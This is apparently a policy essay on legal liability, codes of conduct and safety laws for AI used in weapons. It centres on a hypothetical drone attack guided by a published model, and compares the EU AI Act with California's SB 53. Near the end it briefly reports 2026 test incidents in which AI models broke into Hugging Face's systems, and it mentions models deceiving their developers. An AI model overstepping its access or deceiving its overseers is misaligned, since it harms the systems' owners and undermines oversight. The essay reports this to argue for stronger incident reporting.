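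An AI convention would have to omit two exceptions found in the oil and nuclear conventions. Both conventions excuse the operator if war or civil war causes the damage, and the oil convention also excuses a shipowner if someone else's deliberate act was the sole cause of the spill. Either exception would defeat the claim in the hypothetical case, and deliberate misuse is the main danger an AI convention is supposed to cover.

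Insurers would object because they usually exclude war and dislike losses that all occur at once. The NotPetya attack alone caused more than nine times the damage that the largest oil-spill compensation fund could cover. A public fund would probably have to cover the biggest losses, financed by a levy on companies that buy large amounts of computing power.

Governments would also need to decide who counts as the operator. A tanker has one registered owner, but different people may train, adapt, host and use an AI model. If only the user were liable, most victims would have a claim against somebody with no money, but it would be unfair to hold the original developer liable for everything if a stranger had rebuilt the model. A workable compromise would be to hold the developer liable when the model needed only modest adaptation to cause the harm, which resembles Gupta and Reddie's test for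 a weaponised system.

The liability limit should depend on what tests show a model can do. Tonnage works for ships because a bigger tanker can spill more oil, but a model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Port officials check a tanker's insurance certificate, and platforms such as Hugging Face could check for insurance before accepting a model, though someone determined to avoid the check could use a file-sharing network.

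Large developers might accept such a bargain to get the liability cap, much as nuclear suppliers in the 1950s wanted protection from liability before they would build reactors. Small open-source developers would have more to lose because some could not afford any insurance. The convention should therefore apply only to models that have shown weapon-like abilities in tests.

### A claim against the company in State A

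The survivors could sue in State C, where the attack happened, but the company probably has no property there, and State A's courts might not enforce the judgment. A suit in State A would be more useful. If State A is in the European Union, its courts must generally hear a claim against a local company, and would normally apply the law of State C because the injuries occurred there. If State A is the United States, the Cisco ruling leaves the survivors with a negligence claim under U.S. state law, and the judge might decide that the case should be heard in State C instead.

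Victims have had some success in suing companies in the companies' home countries for harm abroad. Global Policy Forum's *From the Limbu v Dyson case to global rule-making* cites an English case that Zambian villagers brought against the mining company Vedanta over pollution from a copper mine. It notes that courts look for a degree of control by the parent company. The company in State A controlled neither the man in State B nor the armed group.

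The survivors would have to show that a careful company would not have released the model. Although voluntary, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights could help them. In 2021 a Dutch court used the principles to interpret the oil company Shell's duty of care in a climate case, though an appeals court overturned the resulting order in 2024. If the company never tested whether its model could track people, or ignored a warning from its own engineer, a judge might well find it negligent.

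Strict liability for defective products would probably not help. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the model worked as its maker designed it to.

The claim would most likely fail on causation, because two sets of people made deliberate choices after the release. The company could not use the government contractor defence or rely on a licence, since no government was involved. If it kept offering the model after the first attack, its position after a second would be much worse, in both civil and criminal court. The man in State B would be easier to hold liable if the survivors could find him, but he is unlikely to be able to pay for a destroyed town.

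War torts would not change this result, because no state launched the drones. Under an operator convention without the exceptions for war and deliberate misuse, the survivors would have to prove only that the company's model guided the drones and what losses the attack caused them. They could then collect from the insurer up to the limit. An insurer might also refuse to cover a free drone-targeting model, and without cover the company could not lawfully publish it.

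## Codes of conduct, outside audits and safety laws for AI developers

A company can quickly adopt or drop a rule about weapons without waiting for a treaty or legislation. Voluntary codes have changed how some armed groups behave, and perhaps some private security companies. AI developers have loosened several of their promises since 2024. The European Union and California now have laws that can make some of the remaining promises legally binding, but only for large models.

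### The UNIDIR framework

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) advises governments and has no power over companies. At the REAIM summit in February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, which UNIDIR (2026) described as a practical set of voluntary guidelines. UNIDIR's web page, *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, calls the framework "proposed" and invites companies to help develop it. According to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, UNIDIR was still consulting defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors in October, so companies had no finished text to follow.

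The guidelines are meant to cover a company's choices about design, data, testing, and maintenance after delivery. They should also show governments what to ask for when they buy military AI. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) reports that they will apply at the design and development stage, a stage the CCW experts cut from their own text in September. A voluntary document can include such rules because no government has to agree to be bound by them.

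The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others chose not to be named publicly. UNIDIR states that contributing implies neither endorsement nor binding commitment, so a company can help write a rule against careless testing without being bound to follow it. Before the launch, industry representatives also met UNIDIR privately, under a rule that lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Secrecy may make a military supplier more candid about how customers could misuse its products, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether drone makers took part or what they wanted left out.

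*Time to address the human rights implications of AI*, by the campaign group Privacy International, argues that companies should stop developing, selling or servicing autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control. It bases this on the UN Guiding Principles, which UNIDIR also intends to use. A framework that Microsoft and several unnamed firms are helping to write is unlikely to go that far, but it could still set useful standards for testing.

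### Private security companies

Governments faced a similar problem in the 2000s, when they hired armed contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan without settling who would supervise them. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross started talks in 2006, and 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document in 2008. It now has the support of 61 states and three international organisations, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's page *The Montreux Document*.

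The Montreux Document sets out the existing duties of the state that hires a security company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. It also recommends good practices, such as licensing. It creates no new obligations, which helps explain why so many governments support it.

The results vary by country. Switzerland had no federal law on private security companies when Aegis Defence Services, which worked in conflict areas, opened an office there. According to FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today than it has been*, the resulting debate added impetus to a Swiss law on security services abroad. But a study on the Montreux Document's fifth anniversary, summarised in DCAF's *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct*, found that national licensing systems often lacked resources and applied low standards, and that many states monitored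 companies weakly.

A separate body, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), deals with the private security companies themselves. Governments, companies and civil society groups hold equal numbers of seats on its board. A certified company has passed an independent audit, reports regularly to ICoCA and accepts a complaints procedure. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 177 companies, 85 of them certified, but only eight member governments. The number of companies has grown by nearly 18% a year since 2022, partly because mining firms and other clients increasingly ask for certification before they hire guards.

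There is less evidence that certification changes how guards behave. ICoCA received nine complaints against security companies in 2025, had seven active concerns about compliance and expelled nobody. These figures could mean that members behave well, that victims do not know where to complain, or that ICoCA is reluctant to lose members because they partly finance it.

ICoCA carried out its first field-based review only in December 2024, at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, after UN experts had alleged human rights violations there. ICoCA found no credible evidence of abuse by the certified company guarding the mine. However, it did not investigate the public security forces, and it gave its detailed report to the company and the mine's owner. Sorcha MacLeod and Rebecca DeWinter-Schmitt had earlier studied the certification system through interviews, observation and public data. In *Certifying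 Private Security Companies*, they concluded that without specific extra checks, certification might not make companies take human rights seriously, and that standards could even slip.

ICoCA is considering whether to revise its code to cover new technology. A student research group working with it recommended that the code cover drones and AI and apply to technology companies that test weapons in a war zone while aiding one side. Certification could work for a drone maker whose customers demanded it, but the publisher of a free model has no paying customers to insist on an audit.

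### Armed groups that promise to follow the rules

Non-state armed groups cannot join treaties, although the law of war binds them. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, offers them a substitute called a Deed of Commitment. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* lists five, on anti-personnel mines, children, sexual violence, health care and starvation. A group's leaders sign the deed and agree to let Geneva Call check that the group complies.

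A group can sign the deed only if its orders reach every level of command and Geneva Call's staff have free access to its territory. If Geneva Call confirms a violation, it first privately presses the group's leaders to correct it. It can eventually publish the violation and repudiate the deed, but says it has never had to do so.

By January 2019, Geneva Call had dealt with 120-odd groups, and more than 60 of them had signed at least one deed. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 186 groups engaged that year and 15 new written commitments in six countries. Some of those commitments were looser unilateral declarations, so the 15 cannot be added to the number of deeds.

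The evidence of compliance is strongest for the mine deed. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, had destroyed 20,493 mines by 2019. *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?* (Konaev and Fazal, 2018) describes very high compliance among signatories, including in reporting their stocks and possible violations. But the groups that sign are not typical. Strong secessionist groups were almost 60% more likely to sign than weak ones, probably because they wanted international recognition and could do without a cheap weapon. The independence movement in Sudan had stopped using mines before it signed.

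Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, in *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, tried to separate the effect of signing from these differences. They compared mine use by armed groups in countries where Geneva Call worked, using data up to 2009. In a simple comparison, signatories used mines about as often as other groups. When a second model estimated the decision to sign together with later mine use, the deed significantly reduced mine use. Groups otherwise inclined to use mines were probably more likely to sign, partly because Geneva Call sought them out, which would have hidden the reduction in the simple comparison.

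That is encouraging, particularly since the same method showed no clear effect of the states' own mine treaty on governments. But the result depends heavily on the statistical model, there were few signatories, and the data also included bombs set off by remote control, which the deed does not target.

Governments can also obstruct the system. Konaev and Fazal report that Turkey consistently denied Geneva Call access. The Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia declined to sign because the government would not allow inspections, so the group could not disprove false accusations.

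None of the five deeds deals with autonomous weapons. Geneva Call has some relevant experience, because it helped Ukraine's armed forces write guidance on the lawful use of drones, which reached an estimated 8,950 people in 2025. A sixth deed could commit armed groups not to let software choose human targets. Inspectors would find compliance much harder to verify than the destruction of mines, since a fighter can delete a model in front of them and keep a copy on a phone. The deed might still influence a group that wants recognition, but the attackers in the invented case, who launched drones at a town full of civilians, would be poor candidates.

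### Promises that AI companies changed

In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Its new principles call for human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. By December 2025, the Pentagon was offering its staff Google's Gemini model on GenAI.mil.

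OpenAI had made a similar change in January 2024, when it deleted its general ban on military use but kept its ban on developing weapons. People outside these companies had no legal right to object because the companies' published principles were not contracts with the public.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause its own development work if its safeguards could not keep up with the dangers of its models. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This reasoning is sound up to a point, and it is a good argument for a rule that binds every developer at once. But a promise to pause is valuable only when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage, and competition was always going to create that disadvantage.

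In the same month, Anthropic kept its two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, so a company can keep a promise under considerable pressure if the people running it at the time choose to.

AI developers' usage policies restrict what ordinary customers can do with their services. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids using its services to develop, buy or use weapons, including conventional ones. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids designing or producing weapons. Both companies enforce their rules by watching for misuse and closing accounts, but they can negotiate different terms with governments.

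Meta could not prevent military use of Llama, its open-weight model, although the licence banned it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early version for military intelligence work. Meta called this use unauthorised, and within days it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

### Evaluators inside the companies

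Outsiders cannot tell from a developer's publications alone whether it keeps its promises. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

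OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's first results from such access came in November, when it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Without that access, a reader of the August report would have had little chance of discovering this.

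In the same assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and a detailed account of a model's hacking methods would raise a similar one. But the redactions force readers to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the basis for it. A government office with security clearance could receive the full version, which would protect the secrets without letting the company decide who sees the evidence.

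The comparison with banks also overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot send them away. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it, and a developer with more to hide can choose not to invite anyone. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which matters to a company that markets itself as careful, but it cannot stop a release.

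### European and Californian law

Domestic law can make some safety measures mandatory for AI developers. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026.

| | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
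|---|---|---|
| Who has the main safety duties | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training calculations | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; within 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
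| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | California's attorney general |

The EU's AI Act sets developers' duties, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. The code names four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. It also normally calls for independent outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign the code. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show the European Commission that their own methods are adequate. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

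SB 53 leaves more to the developer. A large developer writes its own framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, and California can penalise it for breaking that framework. This makes a voluntary policy enforceable, but the developer can still change the policy if it publishes the new version and explains why within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. It also does not require outside evaluators, although a large developer must disclose to what extent it used them.

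The penalties also differ greatly. For a company with $500 million in revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the European maximum is at least 3%. For a developer with revenue in the tens of billions, a Californian fine would be negligible. SB 53 may have more effect by protecting employees who report serious dangers, because regulators seldom learn about hidden risks any other way.

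The break-ins during tests in 2026 show where both laws may fall short. Most of the incidents that California requires developers to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and OpenAI's models injured nobody when they entered Hugging Face's systems. A model's deception of its developer can also be reportable, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to report them. However, the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research before release, so it is unclear whether the duty covers an unreleased research model like one of those involved. Both laws would be more useful if they clearly required developers to report every time a model breaks into a real system, even if nobody is hurt.

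Like the AI Act, California's SB 53 leaves a gap for military work, because it does not count risks from lawful federal government activity as catastrophic risks. The Justice Department may also challenge the law, since President Trump ordered the department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

### Developers below the thresholds

The EU and California laws both concentrate on companies that spend heavily on training. This is reasonable for general models because those companies usually reach dangerous abilities first, but developers that catch up months later may never cross a threshold. The European Commission can respond by designating a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. California would have to change its law, though its technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year.

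Safety laws are harder to enforce against firms abroad. The AI Act requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but a developer with no European office, customers or assets could ignore a fine.

Most people who adapt a model also avoid a provider's obligations. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The man in State B could adapt the targeting model on an ordinary graphics card.

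The company in State A, whose small model already falls outside the AI Act's rules, would not be covered by SB 53 either, even if it had an office in San Francisco. An attack using the model might also kill fewer than 50 people, the threshold for a catastrophe under the California law. A law meant for such companies could require anyone publishing a program that steers a drone towards people to test it first and name a person responsible for it. Honest small firms would probably comply, and officials could ask hosting platforms to remove models whose publishers had not complied.
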